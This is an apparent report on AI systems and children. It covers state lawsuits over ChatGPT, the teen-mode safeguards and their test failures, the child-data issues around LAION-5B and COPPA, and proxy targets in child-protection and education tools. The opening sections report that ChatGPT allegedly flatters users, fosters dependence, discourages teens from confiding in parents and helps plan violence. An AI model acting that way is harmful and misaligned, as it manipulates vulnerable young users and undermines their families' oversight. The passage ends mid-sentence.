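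Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). According to Benzinga's *Florida takes OpenAI to court, claims ChatGPT endangers users*, the complaint also alleges a commercial motive, saying that ChatGPT's habit of affirming users deepens their dependence, which brings OpenAI more engagement, more training material and a higher valuation. OpenAI responded that it was "committed to getting this right".

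On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The states say that ChatGPT then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

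OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That is far less than the 40 minutes in Instagram's milestone for 2023, but the average doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend. If 95 teenagers use ChatGPT for 8 minutes a day and five use it for two hours, the average is 13.6 minutes.

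OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports part of the states' case by confirming that users' approval helped to train the model, that the company's tests included usage patterns, and that the resulting chatbot pleased people too much. It doesn't show that OpenAI set out to make anyone dependent, and the company began to withdraw the update within days. Florida's argument about valuation supplies a motive, but proof that the company trained its models for engagement would have to come from its records. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* describes a separate inquiry led by New York and California, in which New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement, retention and activities involving minors.

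### What developers have changed for under-18s

Developers also write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them, which can counteract its tendency to seek users' approval, but the rules themselves can be bad. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* describes a letter to twelve AI companies in which 44 state attorneys general cited internal Meta documents that let the company's AI assistants "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use companion apps such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika.

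OpenAI launched a separate mode for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The chatbot also reminds them to take breaks. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. Study tools steer pupils away from ready-made answers.

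Common Sense Media's research arm tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some had become worse since the launch. OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

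The teen rules can help only the teenagers OpenAI identifies. The company places people in the teen mode if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the software catches 80 per cent of them but also mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. The teen mode would contain 80 minors and 45 adults, and 20 minors would remain in the adult version. To catch those 20, OpenAI would probably have to restrict more adults.

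In practice the software may catch far fewer. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that testers registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teen mode, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. These test accounts don't give a detection rate for real teenagers, but a user who states their age as 13 should be the easiest case to detect.

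Parental alerts also performed badly. In a 2025 test by Common Sense Media, they often arrived more than 24 hours after a conversation about suicide or self-harm. In 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts.

The evidence on attachment is mixed. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT's teen mode had mostly dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to prolong conversations. But it still invited users to stay in other ways, and the testers found such cues "pervasive even in crisis situations". A good counsellor also keeps a suicidal teenager talking, but does so to get them to someone who can help. The researchers measured what ChatGPT wrote to testers, so their results can't show whether the new rules have made real teenagers less dependent on it.

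Teenagers can also set ChatGPT to be friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out that this may conflict with the rule against encouraging emotional dependence, because a warm voice can affect a teenager whatever the chatbot says about its own nature. If the preferences Kim and colleagues found carry over to these settings, the teenagers who choose the warmest version will tend to be more anxious.

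## Whose data do the systems learn from?

Software that estimates a user's age, like the software behind ChatGPT's teen mode, has to learn from examples of children, which are scarce. Most AI systems that children use have learned mainly from adults, and some serve children worse as a result. Collecting more data from children could help, but developers have taken children's data without a sound basis. The image collection LAION-5B also contained links to images of child sexual abuse. American privacy law restricts the collection of children's data, which also makes it harder to build software that can recognise a child.

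### Recommendations learned from adults

*Are Recommender Systems Serving Children* (Ungruh, 2025) describes a project at Delft University of Technology on "child-aware" recommender systems, which serve a general audience but take account of the children in it. The project audits whether recommendations fit children's preferences and whether they expose children to unsuitable content.

Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) studied preferences using public records of what people watched, listened to and read in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*. The table gives their results for one common method, which predicts a user's choices from patterns in everyone's past choices. A score of 1 would mean that the items a user chose filled the top of the list of recommendations. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

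| | Children's share of recorded choices | Score for children | Score for main adult group | Score for children, trained on children's data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2.8% | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.197 |
| Music | 10.8% | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Books | 2.9% | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.034 |

Children got worse film recommendations than adults but better music recommendations, probably because recommender systems favour popular items and children in the music data played popular songs repeatedly. Children chose less popular films and books. The scores for their book recommendations were not clearly different from adults', but the genres they were offered matched their tastes less well.

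Removing the adults made results worse for children in all three cases. For films, it cut the number of users in the data from 5,949 to 218, and the method could no longer use adults' choices to identify which films go together. A shortage of children's data is therefore a reason to add more of it rather than exclude adults.

To audit the suitability of recommendations, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Is Not Enough*, ran eight recommendation methods on film and anime data and produced 25 recommendations per user. Depending on the method and the data, 32 to 48 per cent of children's recommendations were rated for people aged 17 and over or for adults only. A typical 16-year-old anime viewer got 11 such titles out of 25.

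Children often choose these titles themselves, so the lists partly reflect their own habits. But 174 of the anime viewers under 18 had never chosen a title rated 17 and over, and one method still filled 26 per cent of their lists with such titles. Every one of these viewers got at least one. Such titles make up 13 per cent of the anime catalogue but 27 per cent of all users' choices, and the method made them even more prominent.

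The usual accuracy scores barely showed this, because children's scores were only slightly lower than other users'. More data from children would not necessarily solve the problem, since the methods are designed to predict choices and have no term for suitability. A platform could use a film's age rating and would need to know only the child's age. But ratings are crude, and Ungruh reports that a study of song lyrics found expressions unsuitable for some children in almost every song. *Mirror, Mirror*, another Delft study, found that all the methods it tested often recommended films and books containing stereotypes, which an age rating may not reflect.

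### Speech recognisers that mishear children

Speech recognition offers a more direct measure of how well a system serves children, because researchers can compare its output with what the child said. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a girl reads "I can see the ship" and the software writes "I can see a sheep", the rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the software adds words she didn't say.

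*Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports one system with an error rate of 12 per cent for adults and 18 per cent for children, including some aged three to five. In recordings from American homes, the rates were 30 to 37 per cent for adults and 21 to 111 per cent for children, with the youngest at the high end. The gap can be much wider in other languages. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), a medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, had an error rate of 119 per cent on Arabic-speaking children, compared with 60 and 20 per cent on two Arabic datasets of mainly adult speech. The best version still had an error rate of 66 per cent on the children.

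Sometimes the software doesn't register that a child has spoken. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) found that a model trained only on adults missed almost 18 per cent of children's speech sounds. The problem is worse for children with speech impairments, whom a speech therapist would most want the software to understand.

*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) attributes children's higher error rates partly to Whisper's probable reliance on adult speech for training and partly to children's less stable pronunciation. Error rates are lower on easier recordings. In *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025), Whisper's error rate was about 9 per cent when children read aloud, and the researchers reduced it to 8.1 per cent without retraining the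 model. A reading app with that error rate could still mark a child down for words she read correctly.

### Children's images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a collection of 5.86 billion links to images, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit organisation, extracted the links from web pages archived by Common Crawl, another non-profit, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). This method picks up photographs of children on public family blogs as readily as pictures of objects.

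*LAION-5B* (2022) acknowledges that people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication. It offers a search tool and advises anyone who finds sensitive data to ask the host website to delete it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that LAION gave a similar answer to someone who found their own medical records. A child is even less likely to know that the collection exists, let alone search it and contact a website.

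In 2023 the researcher David Thiel searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material, partly by comparing hashes (digital fingerprints of files). *The Algorithmic Gaze* puts the number of images he found at "over a thousand", while *Who's in and who's out* (2024) puts it at "thousands". LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023.

LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its LAION-5B dataset, in August 2024. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION worked with child protection organisations to check the collection against more than 16 million hashes of known illegal material, and removed 2,236 links without opening the images. Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, so it can miss new ones.

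Some developers now filter further. *MONET* (2026), a newer image dataset, kept LAION images only if they also appeared in a vetted part of Re-LAION, a requirement that excluded 1.29 million. It then removed another 1.19 million that at least one detector had flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. But filters like these look for harmful content, so an innocent photograph of a child can pass even if neither she nor her parents agreed to its use.

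Cleaning a collection doesn't change models already trained on it. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a subset of LAION's images. Other companies also used LAION-5B in commercial products, although LAION had advised against doing so without careful checks.

### What American law allows companies to collect

Feeds also build profiles from what children watch, skip and tap. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to services directed at children and to any other service that knows a particular user is under 13. These services must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal information, including through passive tracking. A general service needs no consent if it doesn't know a user is under 13, so COPPA gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

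The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces COPPA through a detailed rule. It amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) and the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) set out the main requirements:

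- A company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to others for purposes that aren't integral to its service. The FTC says that training AI is one of these purposes.
- A company may keep the data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected them, and never indefinitely. It must publish a timetable for deletion.
- Personal information now includes voiceprints, facial templates and other biometric identifiers.
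- Advertising based on a child's behaviour must be off unless a parent opts in, and a company can't shut out a child whose parent refuses.

The FTC's comment on AI training concerns disclosure to third parties. A company that trains its own model doesn't need the separate consent, but when it asks parents for permission to collect the data, it must tell them how it intends to use the data.

The FTC has also required companies to destroy models built on children's data. Its 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected information from children under 13 without parental consent. The company had to delete the information and destroy any algorithms derived from it. A 2023 order against Edmodo, an education platform, imposed a similar requirement. If the companies had only had to delete the data, they could have kept the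 algorithms they developed with it.

The rules are less clear when a company collects data lawfully and a parent later withdraws consent. The company can delete a child's record from a database, but a model has no separate record of her to delete. Training has mixed her data with everyone else's in the model's internal numbers, so the surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her data. Data Protection Report notes that the FTC hasn't explained what a company must do in this case, or how the duty to delete applies to training data.

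### Why it is hard to recognise a 12-year-old

Instagram's minimum age is 13, so younger children usually have to give a false age to join. Suppose 1,000 accounts list an age of 13, but 300 of them belong to younger children. A classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) trained on stated ages would treat all 1,000 as examples of 13-year-olds and learn to mistake 11-year-olds for 13-year-olds. To correct this, Meta needs accounts that it knows belong to under-13s, but COPPA restricts its use of those children's data.

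In its August 2026 ruling against Meta, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that this restriction makes it harder for the company to train an age classifier. Users near 18 often have a driving licence or purchase records that can confirm their age, but those near 13 usually have neither. The court also concluded that COPPA prevented it from ordering Meta to ask children for personal data or track them passively, even to check their ages.

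The court ordered Meta to try to develop a model for recognising under-13s within two years, as far as COPPA allows. Meta must also delete the accounts and personal information of users under 13. Deleting this data protects those children, but it removes the confirmed examples the model could learn from. The order leaves Meta with other clues, such as reports from schools and posts in which users reveal their age.

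COPPA is a smaller obstacle than the ruling implies, because it lets companies collect children's data with their parents' consent. Meta could recruit families who volunteer, although they might differ from families whose children use Instagram secretly.

To make age checks easier, the FTC said in its *COPPA* policy statement of February 2026 that it would not take action against general services that collect data without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. This addresses what PPC Land's *FTC gives age verification tech a COPPA enforcement shield* calls a paradox, in which a company must collect data to find out whether it needed permission to collect them. But the company must delete the data promptly and can't use them for anything else, so it may be unable to keep the result of an age check to train a better classifier. The New Mexico court gave the statement little weight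 because it doesn't change the rule itself.

Checking users' ages can also create legal obligations for companies. A company that learns a user is 11 must comply with COPPA for that user from then on. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* said this "puts companies in a bind" if the rest of their compliance is weak.

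### Ways to manage with less data from children

Developers can use synthetic data, such as records of simulated children using a feed for months, so that no real child has to give up privacy or see harmful videos. But Ungruh points out that simulations typically assume all users choose in the same way, and reports that a study from the Delft project found that such simulations failed to reproduce individuals' behaviour. Children's tastes also change as they grow. Developers would still need some data from real children to check whether the simulated ones behave like them.

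Another option is to process data on the child's phone or tablet, so that her recordings never reach the company. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) is one example of work towards this. But small devices need small models, which can perform much worse on children's speech. In the Arabic tests, the smallest version of Whisper had an error rate of 415 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the best large one. Training a small model on children's speech may narrow the gap, but that requires recordings of children. The company also learns less about its mistakes if the recordings stay on the device.

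Researchers can instead recruit a panel of children whose families agree to take part. In *Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being*, Huang, Nichols and colleagues (2026) show how little such data may reveal. Their example is Haru, a robot that keeps children company during cancer treatment at a hospital in Seville and screens them for anxiety. One study of the screening had 81 participants, each seen once. Even when a child returns, anonymised records may not show that a girl who was calm in March is the same girl who was anxious in January. A stable identifier for each child would link the records but reduce her privacy. Huang and colleagues suggest federated collection, in which each hospital could keep its own records and share only what a model has learned from them.

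A larger panel wouldn't be enough on its own. If Haru mainly comforts the most anxious children, those children may still be more anxious afterwards than the others, so comfort will appear not to work. Researchers can correct for this only if the robot records why it chose to comfort each child.

A service can also avoid estimating ages by treating everyone as a child until they prove otherwise. The FTC already requires services aimed primarily at children to treat all their users as children. On a general service, most of the burden would fall on adults. In March 2024, Instagram had 1,030,640 adult monthly users in New Mexico, more than five for every user aged 13 to 17. All of those adults would have to prove their age or accept a child's settings. Data collection would shift from children to adults, and a single set of child settings would treat a six-year-old and a 16-year-old alike.

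The New Mexico court chose a narrower default. If Meta believes that a user is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat the user as under 18 until they verify their age. The same rule applies at 13, where a mistake has worse consequences for the user. If Meta mistakes a 14-year-old for a 12-year-old, she has 30 days to prove her age before Meta marks her account for deletion, and she may have no identity document. The court therefore also required an appeal process.

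## What targets do schools and child protection agencies set for AI?

Schools and child protection agencies also give AI systems targets that stand in for something harder to measure, even though they don't earn money from children's attention. An American county predicts which children a court will remove from home, because it has no complete record of abuse. England's exam regulator predicted each school's grades in 2020, and the government dropped the results within days. In Wisconsin, accurate warnings about which students were likely to drop out did not measurably raise graduation rates. In Turkey, a chatbot raised pupils' practice scores but lowered their exam scores.

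| System | Target | What the target stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Predict whether a court will remove a child from home within two years | Serious abuse or neglect |
| England's 2020 grading model | Predict the spread of grades at each school | The grades pupils would have earned in exams |
| Wisconsin's dropout warning system | Predict whether a pupil will graduate | Which pupils need help |
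| Plain chatbot tutor | Help the pupil solve the problem on the screen | Learning to solve such problems alone |

### How Allegheny County scores reports about children

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the tool affects only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied 93,650 reports, of which 85 per cent were in this remaining group.

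The inputs are records that public bodies already hold about everyone named in the report, including parents, other children in the home and alleged perpetrators. These include the child's birth record and records of earlier contact with child protection, the courts and the jail. Race is not an input. The developers chose the inputs and the target, then used a statistical method to calculate the weight of each input from past cases.

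*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the county's data system draws on 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. A family that pays for a private therapist leaves no such record. Critics therefore argue that the tool partly measures poverty and brings more scrutiny to poor families. The tool's creators reply that the extra data may be justified because they make predictions more accurate.

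The tool gives each child in the home a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest. What appears on the screen also depends on the children's ages:

- If the score is above 17 and any child is 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to.
- If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the screener sees a low-risk notice and a recommendation not to investigate, which the screener can ignore without a supervisor's approval.
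- In all other cases the screener sees the number and makes the decision.

### Why the tool predicts removal instead of abuse

Allegheny County cannot train a model on abuse that nobody discovered, but it has a record of every child whom a court removed from home. Courts usually order removal only as a last resort, and *Better Together* (2025), a study of a similar tool in another county, treats removal as an outcome that implies a high risk of maltreatment. Allegheny's investigators don't see the score, so it can't directly influence whether they seek a removal. A high score can still contribute to a removal by making an investigation more likely.

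But adults decide which children to remove from their homes, and those decisions can be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model that predicts removals perfectly would reproduce any such bias in the court and agency decisions it was trained on.

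The target also differs from the screener's job. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that the tool estimates long-term risk, while welfare workers judge whether a child is safe now. A baby left alone tonight may get a low score if the family has no history with the county.

Allegheny County (2019) described the target as a later foster care placement. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use but says it estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This wording refers to harm itself rather than to placement, the proxy for it, so a parent who read it would not learn that the model predicts what a court will do.

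### Accuracy, race and the county's reply

One measure of a model's accuracy is how often it gives a higher score to a child whom a court later removed from home than to one whom it didn't. Guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Allegheny's tool succeeded 72 per cent of the time, according to an internal county report from 2019 that *Better Together* cites. An independent evaluation from the same year found that accuracy rose for children whom screeners sent for investigation and may have fallen slightly for those they turned away, according to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*.

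The main dispute has been about race. In 2022 an Associated Press investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, drew on research from Carnegie Mellon University and raised concerns that such tools could harden racial disparities. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes a study which found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

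Allegheny County replied that several points in the Associated Press article were inaccurate. Allegheny County (2024) later argued that the tool complements human judgement in an office that makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, and that critics should compare it with other ways of making those decisions. That is fair, because screeners without the tool were not neutral. Before 2016, the share of reports they sent for investigation was 11 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children.

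Rittenhouse and colleagues made the comparison the county asked for, using reports from before and after the tool arrived. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half, although the statistical evidence for this second result was weaker. The overall gap in investigations widened again over time, but the reduction lasted for the highest scores, where the county investigates by default. The researchers also counted apparent mistakes:

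| Share of neglect reports | White children, before and after | Black children, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a removal within six months | 1.50% → 1.17% | 3.02% → 2.70% |
| Investigation, but no removal within six months | 37.0% → 35.6% | 42.8% → 41.2% |
| Investigation that confirmed no allegation | 21.7% → 17.8% | 24.8% → 20.2% |

All these rates fell, which is the best evidence that the tool improved decisions in Allegheny. However, two of the three researchers helped build the tool. In the first two rows, whether a decision counts as a mistake depends on whether the child was later removed, which is the outcome the tool predicts. If a court removes a child because the family is poor, the study counts that removal as proof that an investigation was needed. The third row is more independent, though it depends on what investigators chose to confirm.

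Screeners don't always follow such scores. An earlier study, summarised by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that the decisions of Allegheny's screeners moved closer to the scores once the screeners could see them, but that they were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match.

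### England's exam grades in 2020

When the coronavirus pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without them. For each subject, it asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils.

The teachers' grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A levels at the top grade, A*, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020). Some schools were also more generous than others, so a pupil with a cautious teacher would have lost out.

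Ofqual therefore built a model that predicted the spread of grades at each school. It started from the school's past results in the subject and adjusted them if that year's pupils had better or worse earlier exam results than their predecessors. The teachers' ranking then determined who got which grade.

Suppose 40 pupils at a school take history, and in past years about four have earned an A. This year's pupils have slightly better earlier results, so the model predicts five. The teachers think that eight deserve an A. The pupils ranked sixth, seventh and eighth get a B however good their essays are, because the model doesn't take essays as an input. It adjusts for a stronger intake but not for better teaching.

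A letter to the government had warned of this before the results came out. It objected that the method would judge pupils by their school's record and penalise improving schools, according to a release of official emails (Schools Week's *John Dickens*, 2021). Strong pupils at schools with weak past results were likely to lose out. Pupils in small classes had an advantage, because the model gave teachers' generous grades more weight where a subject had fewer than 15 entries. Ofqual said it did this because no statistical model could predict reliably for such small groups.

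The model did well on Ofqual's own measures. Ofqual had tried several versions on data from earlier years and chosen the one that predicted most accurately without systematically affecting protected groups. In a test on 2019 results, it placed more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A level subjects, though an error of one grade can lose a pupil a university place. The share of A levels graded A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points from the previous year. Ofqual also found no evidence of bias against demographic or socio-economic groups.

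Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the model's grades in August 2020, days after the A level results came out. It then let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. The model had kept results close to those of earlier years, which was a reasonable aim for a national exam system, but it gave individual pupils no evidence that they had earned their grades. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later found that average grades rose most at schools with lower past results. This fits the view that the model would have held down grades at those schools, although their grades also had more room to rise.

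### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's system had a less contested target, high school graduation, and predicted how likely each pupil in grades six to nine (roughly ages 11 to 15) was to reach it. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) explains that the state searched through many models, picked some of the best and averaged their predictions. The system ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 inputs, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* notes that schools got no guidance on how to act on the scores.

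Perdomo and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly ten years of data. The system accurately sorted pupils by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could have directed help just as well using only information about pupils' schools and districts, because pupils' surroundings strongly influence who drops out. If so, schools gain little from identifying individual pupils at risk, and a pupil in a struggling school may need better teaching more than an individual risk prediction.

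Early warning systems can help when schools act on the warnings. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that these systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. It also notes that a simple rule, such as an alert when a pupil's average grade falls below a set level, can do some of what machine learning does.

### Why the pupil at highest risk may not gain most from help

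A prediction improves a child's life only if somebody acts on it and the action works. In rough terms:

extra graduates = pupils flagged × share who get help × rise in each helped pupil's chance of graduating

If a school uses a model to flag 100 pupils, helps half of them and raises those pupils' chances of graduating by 10 percentage points, five more pupils will graduate. If the help has no effect, improving the model will not increase the number of graduates.

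Ranking pupils by risk can also send help to the wrong ones. In this invented example, a school can afford to help one of two pupils:

| | Chance of graduating without help | Chance with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil A | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Pupil B | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

A system that predicts graduation puts pupil A first, but pupil B would gain ten times as much from help. To rank pupils by gain, the school has to know what effect its help has, which is hard to learn from old records of who graduated. It would need to compare similar pupils who did and didn't get help, ideally in a randomised trial. Some schools might still choose A because they believe the worst-off pupil has the strongest claim, but a risk score can't settle that question of fairness.

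Successful help makes a model that predicts dropout look less accurate. Suppose it flags 100 pupils, 60 of whom would drop out without help, and a tutoring scheme keeps 30 of those 60 in school. Only 30 flagged pupils then drop out, so the share of correct warnings falls from 60 to 30 per cent. An official who judged the system by its accuracy might cancel it in the year it helped the most pupils.

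*Better Together* describes a rare test of whether risk scores improve child protection. The economists Grimon and Mills randomised workers' access to the scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The tool predicted removals, but the experimenters judged it by these injuries, which are a much closer measure of a child's safety. The results suggest that the score freed workers to concentrate on other important details of the report, so the benefit may not have come from following the score.

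The accuracy an agency needs depends on how it uses the prediction. Allegheny County has a second model, Hello Baby, which identifies the families with newborns that might benefit most from support. *AI Mismatches* concludes that moderate accuracy is enough for this purpose. A mistaken offer of support wastes some money, while a mistaken investigation can frighten a family or help break it up.

### When help with practice lowers exam scores

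An AI tutor acts directly on the child, so a school might assume that its benefits will show up as she works. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. For the practice period, the researchers gave classes one of three kinds of support:

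- textbooks and notes only;
- a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to help the pupil solve the current problem;
- the same chatbot with the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not the answer.

| | Practice score (out of 1) | Exam score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 (up 48%) | 0.27 (down 17%) |
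| Chatbot with safeguards | 0.65 (up 127%) | 0.32 (no clear change) |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have adopted either chatbot, but neither led to better exam scores than a textbook. The version with safeguards more than doubled practice scores and avoided nearly all the harm.

The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", which it answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils scored lower in the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch", rather than because of its mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that makes copying more tempting. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those whose chatbot had safeguards overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

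### Newer evidence on AI and learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, combined 14 randomised experiments that tested students without AI afterwards. On average, access to AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations. Only five of the 14 involved school pupils, and their results varied:

| Trial | Pupils | What the AI did | Effect on a test without AI (standard deviations) |
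|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, maths | 839 | Plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| | | Chatbot with safeguards | −0.01 |
| Programming, ages 10 to 17 | 69 | Generated code | −0.05 |
| China, physics | 349 | Gave hints and feedback on homework | +0.03 to +0.21, none statistically clear |
| Nigeria, English | 759 | Chatbot in after-school sessions with a teacher | +0.24 |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,423 | Guided tutoring in half of weekly lessons | +0.26 |

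The two clearest gains came where teachers built the chatbot into their sessions. The Nigerian sessions took place after school, so extra practice may explain part of the gain there. The report on the Sierra Leone trial, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), comes from Google, whose product the trial tested.

Google also helped to run a smaller trial in five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) compared Google's tutoring model with human tutors working alone. Pupils with the AI support solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils with only a human tutor. The trial was exploratory, with 165 pupils, but a human tutor is a much tougher comparison than a textbook.

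Pupils who choose their own tools may fare worse. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for up to 30 months. Among those who started using AI, homework scores rose by 18 per cent and the time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. About four in five AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably having the AI do the work. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams.

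This observational study compared pupils who took up AI with those who never did, and relied on pupils' own reports of when they started. A pupil who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI for that reason. Still, the 20 per cent fall in monthly exam scores is close to the 17 per cent fall with the plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear, and short trials would miss a harm that builds up this slowly.

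Averages across studies also need careful interpretation. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is an analysis of AI in maths teaching that is updated every two months. The November version covers 37 studies and finds an average gain of 0.52 standard deviations, with larger effects where AI supplemented a teacher. That is more than twice the figure from Contractor and Reyes, who accepted only randomised experiments with at least 50 participants and a test taken without AI. Strohmaier and colleagues also report that in April 2026 a journal retracted one of the most cited earlier analyses, which had reported large benefits from ChatGPT, because of discrepancies.

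### A tutor that chooses practice by expected progress

Two of the researchers from the Turkish trial later helped to build a system with a different target. In Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the software chooses each pupil's next programming problem by estimating what will most improve her mastery:

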